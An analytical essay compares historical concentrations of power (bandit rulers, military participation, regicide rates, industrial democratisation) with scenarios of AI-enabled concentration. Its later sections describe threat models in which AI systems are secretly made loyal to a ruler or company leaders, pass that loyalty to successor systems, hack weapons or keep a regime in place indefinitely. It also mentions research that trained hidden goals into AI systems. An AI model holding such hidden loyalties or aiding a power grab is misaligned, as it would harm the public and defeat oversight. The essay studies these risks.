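The ruler also has a reason to improve the district. If he takes half the harvest, he will pay 10 sacks for a canal as long as it adds at least 20. He won't build one that adds only 15, even though the farmers as a group would gain from it. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

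Olson doesn't expect revolt to limit the ruler much. A farmer who joins a revolt bears all of his own risk but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so most farmers wait for others to act. Autocrats usually fall for other reasons, such as a disputed succession, and often another autocrat takes over.

Rivals can make a ruler treat the population worse. If he expects to lose power within a year, he has no reason to care about later harvests and will seize whatever he can, as a roving bandit would. Rivals help the population only if none of them can defeat the rest. In Olson's account of the English settlement of 1689, no faction could subdue the others after the civil wars, so they shared power through parliament. But if each leader controls his own territory, the same balance of force can produce many small autocracies.

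Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real settled bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not behave like profit-maximisers. Mao's government badly damaged the harvests it lived on. Olson also claims that Rome eventually taxed at or above the rate that would have raised the most revenue. That claim is hard to reconcile with government spending of about 5% of output in the second century, unless later emperors taxed much more heavily or landowners had already taken most of what farmers could spare.

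### The number of fighters and the cost of weapons

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski thought that all power ultimately rests on force. History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* summarises his view that the people who hold military power nearly always form the top layer of society. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he therefore compared societies by their military participation ratio, the share of the population that fights in its wars. A small group of fighters can live off everyone else, but as more people fight, there are fewer defenceless people to exploit and more armed people who expect a share. Andreski concluded that inequality should fall as the ratio rises.

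The share of people who served as soldiers, or could be called on to fight, varied enormously. In the second century AD, Rome's nearly 400,000 soldiers were about 0.6% of the empire's population. In fourth-century BC Athens, adult male citizens were 10 to 12% of residents, and the city could call on most of them to fight.

The political scientist Carles Boix puts more weight on weapons. His 2015 book *Political Order and Inequality* begins with simple societies in which some people become more productive, for instance through irrigation or better fish traps. Robert Wade, reviewing the book for the LSE (2015), explains that these "producers" want to keep cooperating peacefully, while people who have fallen behind are tempted to become "looters". The form of government then depends on which side has the military advantage. According to a review reposted by Diplomatizzando (2015), Boix holds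 that horses favoured looters and led to monarchies, while navies favoured producers and led to republics. He expects more inequality under monarchies.

Expensive weapons favour a fighting elite because few people can afford them. Learning to use them also takes a farmer away from his fields for months, while a man who lives by plunder gives up much less. In the book's chapter *Warfare*, Boix argues that monarchies spread as the cost of war fell for bandits relative to producers.

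He admits that this is hard to test, partly because weapons and the organisation of armies change together. Skeletons provide some indirect evidence. In an abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Boix and Frances Rosenbluth find that intensive farming increased inequalities in health and height, but that political institutions mattered too. These institutions seem to have depended partly on military technology and the danger of invasion. Alesina (2016), in *Review of Political Order and Inequality*, sympathises with the book's basic idea but wants more detailed evidence in places.

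### Chariots and knights

Horse-drawn war chariots spread through the Near East in the first half of the second millennium BCE. A chariot needed trained horses, a driver, usually an archer, and craftsmen who could build light wheels. Palace clerks at Knossos in Crete kept lists of chariots and their parts, so the palace apparently controlled much of the equipment. This fits Boix's theory, since hardly any farmer could have equipped himself to fight this way. But kings had ruled Egypt for more than a thousand years before chariots arrived there, so chariots can't explain how monarchy began, though they may have strengthened it.

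The historian Lynn White estimated that equipping a mounted warrior in eighth-century Europe cost about as much as twenty oxen, or the plough teams of at least ten peasant families. Rulers often gave such men land so that they could pay for their horses and armour. White thought the stirrup had led to this practice by making cavalry more effective. His critics reply that other peoples had stirrups without developing the same kind of landed elite. The existence of a landed elite could also have encouraged the use of cavalry, since men who already owned estates could most easily afford to fight on horseback.

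Cheaper ways of fighting sometimes coincided with wider participation in government. In 1302, Flemish townsmen on foot defeated an army of French knights at Courtrai, and at about the same time craft guilds gained a share in governing several Flemish towns. Swiss infantry beat Habsburg armies in the fourteenth century, and open assemblies governed some rural cantons.

England fits this pattern less well. Archers of fairly modest birth helped defeat the French knights at Agincourt in 1415, but fifteen years later parliament restricted the vote in county elections to men with freehold land worth at least 40 shillings a year. The archers had fought for pay under noble captains, whereas the Flemish craftsmen belonged to guilds that could bargain with a town's rulers after the battle.

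### Greek infantry and Athenian rowers

Hoplites, the main Greek foot soldiers, usually bought their own shields, spears and helmets. An Athenian decree from the late sixth century BCE apparently required settlers on the island of Salamis to own arms worth 30 drachmas, about a month's pay for a skilled worker a century later. A reasonably successful farmer could afford that. Aristotle wrote that more people gained a share in government as cities grew and their heavy infantry became stronger.

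Rowers needed no armour, so even the poorest citizens could serve on a warship. An Athenian warship carried 170 rowers, so a fleet of 200 needed 34,000. An anonymous fifth-century critic of the democracy, now known as the Old Oligarch, conceded that it was fair for the poor to have more than the rich, because the poor rowed the ships that made the city powerful. He disliked the arrangement, so he had little reason to invent a justification for it.

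However, the fleet can't explain how Athenian democracy began, because the first democratic reforms date from about 508 BCE, some 25 years before Athens built its large fleet. The fleet is more likely to explain why poorer citizens gained further influence in the decades after that, including through pay for jury service.

Metics and slaves also rowed, but this didn't normally earn them the vote. In 406 BCE, Athens needed crews so badly that it freed slaves who fought at the battle of Arginusae and apparently made them citizens. It didn't make its other slaves the same offer.

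Sparta treated some of its unfree soldiers much worse. The helots, who were forced to farm the Spartans' land, also served as light troops. Thucydides reports that the Spartans once asked the helots to choose the men who had fought best, promising to free those chosen. About 2,000 came forward. The Spartans honoured them in public and then secretly killed them, because they thought the men bold enough to claim their freedom were the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt the story. If it is true, fighting well made these men more dangerous to their masters but gave them no way to protect themselves.

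### The conscripts of Qin

The kingdom of Qin, in western China, is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that soldiers gain a political voice. From the 350s BCE, its minister Shang Yang reorganised the country for war. Officials registered the population and conscripted farmers into huge infantry armies. The historian Sima Qian, writing more than a century after the event, says that one general led 600,000 men against the kingdom of Chu. He probably exaggerated, but Qin conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE, and it couldn't have done so with a small force of nobles in chariots.

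Ancient texts say that a soldier who took an enemy's head rose one rank, out of about twenty, and could receive land and a servant. A higher rank could also reduce his punishment if he broke the law. Shang Yang took privileges away from members of the royal family who had no military achievements. But farmers gained no assembly and no say over taxes or war.

Qin supports part of Andreski's theory. Mass service weakened the hereditary nobility and let some commoners rise, roughly as he would expect. But it didn't reduce the ruler's power over everyone else, and may well have increased it, because the state could use the registers that listed potential soldiers to find taxpayers and labourers too. A high military participation ratio is therefore not enough to give people political power.

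Levy, who studies armies and citizenship, uses the word "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into rights and other rewards in civilian life. The idea helps describe the difference between Qin and Greece. A Greek farmer owned his weapons and fought beside men from his own town, many of whom he also met at the assembly. In Qin, government workshops made weapons in bulk, and officials grouped households into units of five or ten whose members had to report one another's crimes. A Qin soldier who wanted to bargain with the king would have had to organise in front of people who were required to report him. Comparing two societies can't show which of these differences mattered most, but peasants in eastern Europe who lacked strong village organisations had a similar problem.

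Qin's conscripts did help destroy the dynasty. In 209 BCE, floods delayed a group of them on their way to a frontier post. According to Sima Qian, the penalty for lateness was death, so two of their leaders, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, decided they had nothing to lose by rebelling. Legal texts from a Qin official's tomb set only fines for labourers who arrived late, so the story may exaggerate the danger. The revolt spread, and the dynasty fell within three years. Liu Bang, a former local officer, won the war that followed and became the first Han emperor, so the revolt replaced one autocrat with another, as Olson would expect.

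### Mass armies since 1800

European governments began to conscript ordinary men on a large scale in the 1790s, but armies grew most once railways could move and feed them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2014) compares the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the share of the population mobilised. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made mass armies less useful. The study explains the size of armies but doesn't measure what soldiers got in return for fighting.

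In a model by Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), elites needed the population to accept the burden of war once states replaced mercenaries with conscripts. The elites therefore provided more public goods, kept less for themselves, and tried to create a common national identity. Teaching children to love their country could be an easier way for elites to win that acceptance than giving their parents power.

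There is good evidence that mass war led governments to tax the rich more heavily. For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected top tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. Countries that mobilised large armies in the First World War raised these rates much more than countries that did not. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Supporters argued that if the state could conscript poor men to fight, it should also conscript the wealth of the rich. The need for money alone doesn't explain why governments at war took so much more of it from the rich. Giving everyone the vote had much less effect on these taxes than mass war.

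The evidence on political rights is more mixed. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men couldn't vote. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, and the electorate grew from under 8 million to over 21 million. Politicians found it hard to deny the vote to returning soldiers. But Britain had been extending the vote since 1832, mostly without mass wars, so the war may have hastened a change already under way.

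Other soldiers gained much less. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War, but the reforms of 1919 gave only a few per cent of India's population a vote for provincial councils with limited powers. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. More than 30 million people served in the Soviet armed forces during the Second World War, and Stalin conceded no political power to them afterwards. Mass service seems to have helped most where soldiers or their families could already press their claims through parties, unions or elections.

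### How often rulers died by violence

Rulers had good reason to fear armed men, but those men were seldom farmers. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) studies how long emperors survived. Of the 69 who ruled up to 395 CE, 43 were murdered, killed themselves or died in battle. The criminologist Manuel Eisner made a similar count for 45 European monarchies, according to the University of Cambridge. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) covers 448 states in the area of modern China.

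| Rulers | Number | Share who died violently | Deaths included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman emperors, to 395 CE | 69 | 62% | Murder, suicide, battle |
| Later emperors, to 1453 | 106 | About 43% | Murder, suicide, battle |
| European monarchs, 600–1800 | 1,513 | 22% | Murder, battle, accidents |
| Rulers in China, 1046 BCE–1911 CE | 1,948 | 36% | Killing and forced suicide |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the studies count different deaths and define a ruler differently. Smithsonian Magazine, for example, reports that only a fifth of Roman emperors died at the hands of their subjects. The Chinese figure also includes many petty kings from periods when the country was divided. Even so, ruling was dangerous. Fifteen percent of the European monarchs were murdered, or about ten for every thousand years of rule. Chinese rulers died violently at a rate of 29 per thousand years of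 rule.

A Roman emperor was in most danger just after he took power. The risk then fell until about his thirteenth year, when it rose sharply. Emperors who had inherited the throne tended to last longer, and Chinese rulers who had named a successor were also safer. These patterns suggest that many killings were part of a struggle over who should rule and had little to do with how the ruler treated his subjects.

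Rivals killed more rulers than popular uprisings did. Eisner found that most murders of European monarchs served to put a rival on the throne. Killings by neighbouring rulers were the next most common, followed by personal revenge and then killings by outsiders, including angry crowds. In China, peasant uprisings accounted for only 1.4% of the killings, or about ten of nearly 700. Relatives, ministers and invading armies committed the rest.

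That figure probably understates the political effect of peasant revolts. During the revolt against Qin, the powerful court official Zhao Gao forced the second emperor to kill himself, and a rebel commander from a noble family later killed the last Qin ruler. Peasants killed neither ruler, but both might have survived if the conscripts had stayed loyal.

Rulers became safer over time in much of Europe and China. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an anonymous compilation of recent data sets, puts the share of Chinese rulers deposed by elites at about 55% around the year 1000 and 20% by 1800. One explanation, from the political scientist Yuhua Wang, is that emperors protected themselves by accepting a weaker state. That would be another reason Qing taxes were low.

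### Whose loyalty mattered

The emperor Claudius could execute senators, but he owed his throne to the palace guard. After officers of the guard killed his nephew Caligula in 41 CE, its soldiers proclaimed Claudius emperor, and he promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. In 193 the guard killed another emperor and effectively sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who ruled for 66 days.

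Roman emperors also depended on soldiers at the frontier. In *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, Christian and Elbourne (2018) found that low rainfall along the empire's north-eastern border predicted more assassinations of emperors. They suggest that the troops ate local grain, went hungry after a drought and mutinied, which left the emperor without support. The link between rain and assassination doesn't prove each of these steps. If they are right, a failed harvest threatened the emperor because it left his soldiers hungry, regardless of how it affected farmers.

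Emperors who needed soldiers often paid for their loyalty at the farmers' expense. The historian Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, says that the Roman emperor Septimius Severus on his deathbed in 211 told his sons to enrich the soldiers and scorn everyone else. His son Caracalla raised both taxes and army pay, the latter by about half. The army protected farmers from invaders, and many soldiers were farmers' sons, but this didn't make them defend the interests of farmers in general. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian villages and trained them as elite infantry, the janissaries. In 1622 the janissaries deposed and killed a sultan who threatened their position, and the villages gained nothing.

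A ruler's insecurity could make life worse for the people who fed him. Roman emperors in the empire's first three centuries ruled for seven years on average, according to Ramos and colleagues. Under Olson's theory, a ruler who expected such a short reign would care more about next month's army pay than about harvests ten years away.

Some rulers protected farmers because they needed them as soldiers. In the tenth century, Byzantine emperors passed laws to stop powerful landowners from buying up villagers' land, and one of these laws protected the holdings that supported soldiers. The emperors wanted to keep potential rivals from gaining control of troops and taxpayers. Farmers benefited only while the emperors enforced the laws, and farmers could not force them to.

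Villagers whom rulers did not depend on to fight had to ask for help. In 238, the people of Skaptopara, in what is now Bulgaria, complained to the emperor Gordian III that soldiers kept leaving the main road to demand free food and lodging. They warned that if this went on, they would abandon their homes and the emperor would lose their taxes. A villager who served in the emperor's guard delivered the petition. Gordian told them to take the matter to the provincial governor, whose orders the soldiers had already ignored.

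## Whether concentration brought about by AI would be unprecedented

Every ruler so far has needed other people to grow food, collect taxes and fight. Roman emperors had to keep their guards happy, and even Stalin relied on police and local officials. Some writers expect advanced AI to end this dependence, because machines could do the work and the fighting. If they are right, a few people could hold more power than any emperor did.

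Whether concentration of power brought about by AI would be unprecedented depends on what we compare. For example, a government could rule in a familiar way but over more people than ever, or it could reach a familiar degree of control by new means. The table lists five separate questions, with a rough historical benchmark for each.

| Aspect | Question | Historical yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How much could a few people decide for everyone under them? | Stalin's Soviet Union |
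| Cause | Why would power become concentrated? | Rulers who lived off mines instead of taxes |
| Reach | How much of humanity would they control? | Qing China, with about 37% in 1800 |
| Speed | How quickly would it happen? | A day for some coups, a century for Russian serfdom |
| Duration | How long could it last? | Egypt's monarchy, about 3,000 years with interruptions |

### Level and reach

No past society fits the future that 80,000 Hours fears, in which a few people make all the important decisions, and no government today comes close. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but many rival governments rule them. Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world output. This overstates its share of output, because Walmart spends most of its revenue on goods that other firms made.

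That outcome would therefore be unprecedented in level and reach almost by definition, but milder outcomes would not be. If a dictator used AI to watch and police one country, his subjects might live much as Soviet citizens did in the 1930s, when Stalin ruled less than a tenth of humanity.

AI could still give such a dictator more control than Stalin or Mao had. Von Knebel argues that autocrats have been bad at processing information and that AI could remove this weakness. Mao relied on harvest figures that frightened officials had invented. A government with its own sensors and software wouldn't need to ask officials for the figures. But someone has to decide what the software measures, and engineers who fear the leader would have the same reason to hide bad news as Mao's officials did.

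A country or company might come to dominate the world by growing faster than everyone else, without conquering anyone. If a country with 55% of world output grew by 20% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 29 years. 80,000 Hours thinks a country would need to start with more than half of world output, and even the United States has only about a quarter. It thinks the country would also have to give up some trade and stop its technology from spreading.

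*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a lead can widen even if every country follows the same growth path, as long as the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose output at time *t* is e<sup>t²</sup> and the leader is one period ahead. The leader's output is then e<sup>2t+1</sup> times the follower's, or about 20 times at *t* = 1 and nearly 150 times at *t* = 2. With steady exponential growth, e<sup>t</sup>, the leader would always have about 2.7 times as much. Nobody knows whether AI would keep the growth rate rising for long enough to matter.

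### Why industrial elites accepted democracy

Most of the argument about precedent is about causes. In an influential theory, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites share power when they would lose less by sharing it than by refusing. If they share it, voters may tax the rich or divide their estates, but if they refuse, people may revolt, strike or decline to fight.

An elite facing an angry crowd can offer it money or the right to vote. The crowd has little reason to trust an offer of money, because the elite can take the money back once the crowd has gone home. The right to vote is harder to take back. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, is said to have wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

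Garfinkel uses this theory to explain why democracy spread after industrialisation. Voters can easily divide a landlord's fields, and he can't move them abroad. Factory owners have less to fear from voters, because dividing a car factory would probably ruin it and the owner can build the next one in another country. They also gain something from tax-funded schools, since they need educated workers. Industrialisation makes democracy harder to refuse too, because workers in cities can gather and organise more easily than scattered peasants, and a strike at one plant can stop production at many others.

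The following table illustrates the theory with invented numbers, for elites whose wealth is worth 100.

| | Landowners | Factory owners | Owners of automated industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to redistribution under democracy | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Gain from an educated workforce | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Net cost of sharing power** | **60** | **20** | **60** |
| Expected loss from revolts and strikes | 20 | 30 | 1 |
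| Cost of repression | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Cost of refusing** | **30** | **40** | **3** |

The landowners refuse to share power, but the factory owners agree to. The last column shows what Garfinkel fears. If machines did all the work, strikes would be pointless, and automated police could suppress protests cheaply. Most people might live on welfare payments while the rich lived on their investments. Voters would then have more reason to demand redistribution, and owners would gain nothing from paying for schools. Garfinkel thinks we may be living in a short period between industrialisation and automation, the only time when democracy can easily develop.

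He admits that the theory leaves out culture and fails to explain many cases. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are no more likely to be democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since strikers and crowds don't need guns. Von Knebel gives more weight to greater equality, mass armies and the need for educated workers. Full automation could undermine all of these, so Garfinkel's worry doesn't depend on which of them mattered most.

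The early history of industry fits the theory less well. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, points out that the first factories mostly needed unskilled workers. Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and universal suffrage remained out of the question. By 1914, only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections in which all men could vote. Boix thinks democracy became easier to sustain once assembly lines and large companies needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Their wages rose and incomes became more equal.

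If Boix is right, workers could lose political influence long before machines can do everything, because it would be enough for AI to leave most people's skills with little market value. He also warns against treating this as inevitable, because governments in rich countries can compensate people who lose out.

### Needed but powerless

Many lords in farming societies needed their peasants so much that they made them serfs. Automation would reverse this situation in one respect, because an owner who doesn't need workers has no reason to stop them from leaving. In Domar's account, landowners could afford to free their slaves when workers were plentiful, but they still had to hire someone. If a machine could do a labourer's job for the price of five sacks of grain, and the labourer needed ten to live, no landowner would hire him or even keep him as a slave.

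A lord who took too much from his peasants eventually had fewer peasants and less grain. The owner of an automated farm would not face this limit. People without land or investments would depend on tax-funded support, charity or whatever power they still had as voters. Farming societies offer limited evidence about how elites would treat people in this position, because most of that evidence concerns people whose labor elites needed.

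### Tractors and landowners

Farm machinery is a partial test, because it made millions of workers unnecessary within a few decades. California had 25 mechanical tomato harvesters in 1961. By 1967, it had about 1,000, which harvested roughly 80% of the state's tomato acreage. In Malaysia, the share of rice harvested by machine rose from zero in 1970 to more than 80% by 1980.

*Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) argues that tractors made landowners less hostile to democracy, whereas a simple reading of Garfinkel's argument would predict the opposite. It builds on the sociologist Barrington Moore's view that landowners opposed democracy when they relied on cheap labour that couldn't easily leave. In the American South, for example, they opposed voting rights for former slaves and spending on schools and welfare, which would have given workers other options. A landowner with tractors had much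 less reason to care whether farm workers could vote or move away.

The study compares how democratic countries were with how mechanised their farming was. Some of its models compare each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of national traits that don't change. In most of the models, more mechanised farming tended to go with more democracy. Tractors and democracy both spread in the late twentieth century, perhaps for different reasons, so part of this relationship may be a coincidence. It was sometimes weaker when the models allowed for worldwide changes over time.

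*Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* calls this evidence preliminary and correlational. It doesn't measure landowners' opinions directly, and mechanisation often came with richer cities and better schools. Changes in land inequality are a less likely explanation, because they had almost no correlation with changes in the number of tractors (r = −0.07).

The result is still a reason not to assume that elites always become more oppressive when they need fewer workers. Some oppression exists to keep workers in place, and it loses its purpose when the work disappears. But many displaced farm workers moved to cities, where other employers needed them and they could join unions. If AI replaced workers in every industry at once, those who lost their jobs would have nowhere comparable to go.

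### Coups without soldiers

Coups have not required large forces. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such plotters succeed if the rest of the army stays out of the way, perhaps because it is confused or expects them to win, but afterwards they need that army to obey them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human cooperation. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him personally instead of the law. A company's leaders could secretly make their systems loyal to themselves, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to later ones they help build. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could also use it to hack other people's weapons.

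Researchers have already trained AI systems to pursue hidden goals, though Hadshar's account for 80,000 Hours describes those goals as basic and easy to detect. The other developments are still forecasts. For instance, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human control by 2030.

An AI army that couldn't refuse orders would be new. It might mainly protect a ruler from his own circle, since many more rulers have been killed by rivals than by peasants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that modern dictators need supporters to run the state but can't be sure they will stay loyal.

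But machines would need people to design, repair and update them, at least at first. Those people could have the kind of power over a ruler that palace guards once had. A coup in one country would also not come close to giving the plotters control of the world, unless that country was already far ahead of its rivals.

### Losing power without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually stop responding to what people want, even if nobody plans it. In the extreme case, AI systems would make the important decisions with no human in charge, which isn't quite the same as power passing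 to a few people.

This process has a partial precedent in rulers who lived off silver mines and so had less need to bargain with farmers. Von Knebel mentions the Gulf states, which became rich from oil but remain authoritarian. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies could be in a similar position. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Revenue of this kind may do more to preserve an autocracy than to create one.

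In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI could concentrate power even more than feudalism did. A feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and many others, and he lived among them. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots. The robots grow the family's food, build its houses and clean its rooms. The family no longer needs to hire anyone, and because it sells nothing, it pays little tax.

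Carvalho suggests that the closest precedent may be the devastation of indigenous societies under colonial rule. This comparison is more useful where colonists wanted land than where they wanted labour. The Spanish forced people in the Andes to work in silver mines, so they had some interest in keeping them alive. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers in places such as Australia mainly wanted land and so had a reason to get rid of the people who lived on it.

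Colonisation differs in important ways from concentration brought about by AI. Disease caused many of the deaths in colonised societies, and most colonists came from abroad with little obligation to the people they displaced. The owners of AI would live under the same laws as many of the people they replaced, and those people could vote. Carvalho worries that rich families would withdraw from the rest of society and stop caring what happened to it, but he presents this as an unlikely worst case and doesn't estimate its probability.

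### Speed

People can seize power in a day through a coup, but the economic changes that altered the balance between elites and everyone else were usually much slower. Inequality grew over thousands of years after farming began, and labour's share of income in Britain took about half a century to fall by a quarter.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power behind the largest AI systems, by contrast, had been growing about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better methods were reducing the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends are equivalent to computing power growing more than tenfold a year. Once AI can do the work of researchers, it would therefore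 account for most of the growth in total research effort.

The trends are estimates of past changes, although some of the figures for recent AI systems are informal. A century of progress in a decade is a forecast, and slow experiments or a shortage of chips could delay it.

If technology did advance ten times as fast, a government elected for four years would face forty years of change before the next election. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. People who controlled the best AI might be the only ones able to keep up. No earlier ruler had that kind of advantage, though many acted before their opponents understood what was happening.

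### Duration

Some forms of concentrated power lasted for thousands of years, as Egypt's monarchy did, but individual rulers and dynasties didn't. Rulers died or lost power to rivals and invaders, and their heirs often wanted different things.

AI might protect a regime from most of these dangers. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems could keep following a dictator's wishes after he died. If one state controlled the world, no foreign army could overthrow it, and its subjects would have no labour to withhold and too little force to resist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies. Two powers might also use AI to enforce a treaty that neither could later escape.

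However, it is easier to keep the same software than the same policy. Churches and courts have preserved some texts almost unchanged for centuries while disagreeing about what they mean. A dictator's instructions would also have to cover situations he never imagined, and different copies of the software might interpret them differently. It is therefore uncertain whether a regime could preserve its founder's wishes for even a century. If one did, it would be a much greater break with the past than another long-lived dynasty.

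### Why power might stay spread

Power might stay spread out if no company gets far ahead of the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, showing that a system anyone could download might come close to the leading American ones at a much lower cost. Carvalho writes that if powerful AI is cheap to develop and run, AI companies can't threaten to cut off customers or countries. Profits might still go to a few firms that sell applications, just as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment.

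Cheap AI would do less to protect workers. Factory owners could still replace their staff with AI bought from dozens of competing suppliers. Carvalho therefore treats the loss of workers' influence as a danger even without a monopoly. Competition would prevent one company from controlling everything, but it might leave most people with little influence over any of them.

Taxation could help if voters acted early enough. After industrialisation, many countries introduced universal suffrage, pensions and unemployment insurance. Carvalho recommends stronger competition policy, AI systems owned by countries outside the United States, and legislatures with some randomly chosen members. He worries that AI companies would move their profits to tax havens and that self-sufficient families would have no sales or wages to tax. But land and data centres are harder to hide, and governments taxed land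 and harvests long before most people earned wages.

The people who might lose power also start from a much stronger position than medieval peasants did, because they already have votes, courts and newspapers. 80,000 Hours points out that most powerful people would also lose out if one small group took control, so they have a reason to prevent it. Would-be dictators might hesitate to rely on AI for fear it would turn on them.

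How well democratic institutions would hold up is uncertain. 80,000 Hours says that democracies rarely become dictatorships. Von Knebel cites a study which found that democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown only about a fifth of the time. Both claims can be true if most democracies never start to become more autocratic. They imply that voters would do much better to protect their institutions before automation weakens them than to restore them afterwards.

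The agreement among people who expect extreme concentration is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson, Hadshar and von Knebel have all worked at Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford that also published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their arguments may still be right, but they are not independent.

### Where matters stand in 2026

People still do most of the world's work. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, roughly 50 trillion dollars a year, pays for human labour. AI's current share of that work is hard to measure, because many people use it for only part of a task and remain responsible for the result. But employers still need far more workers than they would in Garfinkel's fully automated economy.

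Control of the leading AI systems is much more concentrated than control of the economy. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, partly because training them is so expensive. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost 480 million dollars, by one estimate. Companies also use some of their systems internally without releasing them.

These companies depend on others in turn. According to Carvalho, at the start of 2025 the Taiwanese firm TSMC made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print them. This gives a few firms great influence, but it also means no AI company or government yet controls everything it needs.

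*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons and could change their answers. On average, those who rated the concentration of power gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they adopted practical safeguards. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included this risk, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

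The 18% covers much more than the chance that a few people will rule the world. Saeri and colleagues included rising inequality in their definition of the risk, and they counted a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, less than 0.1% of annual world output, as catastrophic. Much more severe outcomes, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, also counted. The survey shows that many experts take the risk seriously, but not how likely they think the most extreme version is.

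Forecasts of automation vary even more. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap suggests the answers depended heavily on the wording. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system around the middle of 2030, but by July 2026 the site's list of questions gave October 2032.

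### What a precedent would imply

Ten soldiers have overthrown a government, and rulers with their own mines have tended to ignore their subjects. These precedents make similar outcomes with AI more plausible, but we can't infer from them how likely AI is to become powerful enough to cause them, or whether voters would respond in time.

A lack of precedent is weak evidence that something won't happen. Nobody in 1700 had seen incomes rise tenfold or a country in which every adult could vote, but both later happened because conditions changed. A more useful question is whether AI would remove the reasons rulers have needed other people, and whether anything else would restrain those rulers.

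An unprecedented concentration of power could still be less cruel than the rule of the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, in a poor country with ordinary weapons. 80,000 Hours notes that AI might make everyone rich if its owners allowed it, and that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents. But people would have these benefits only as long as the rulers chose to provide them.
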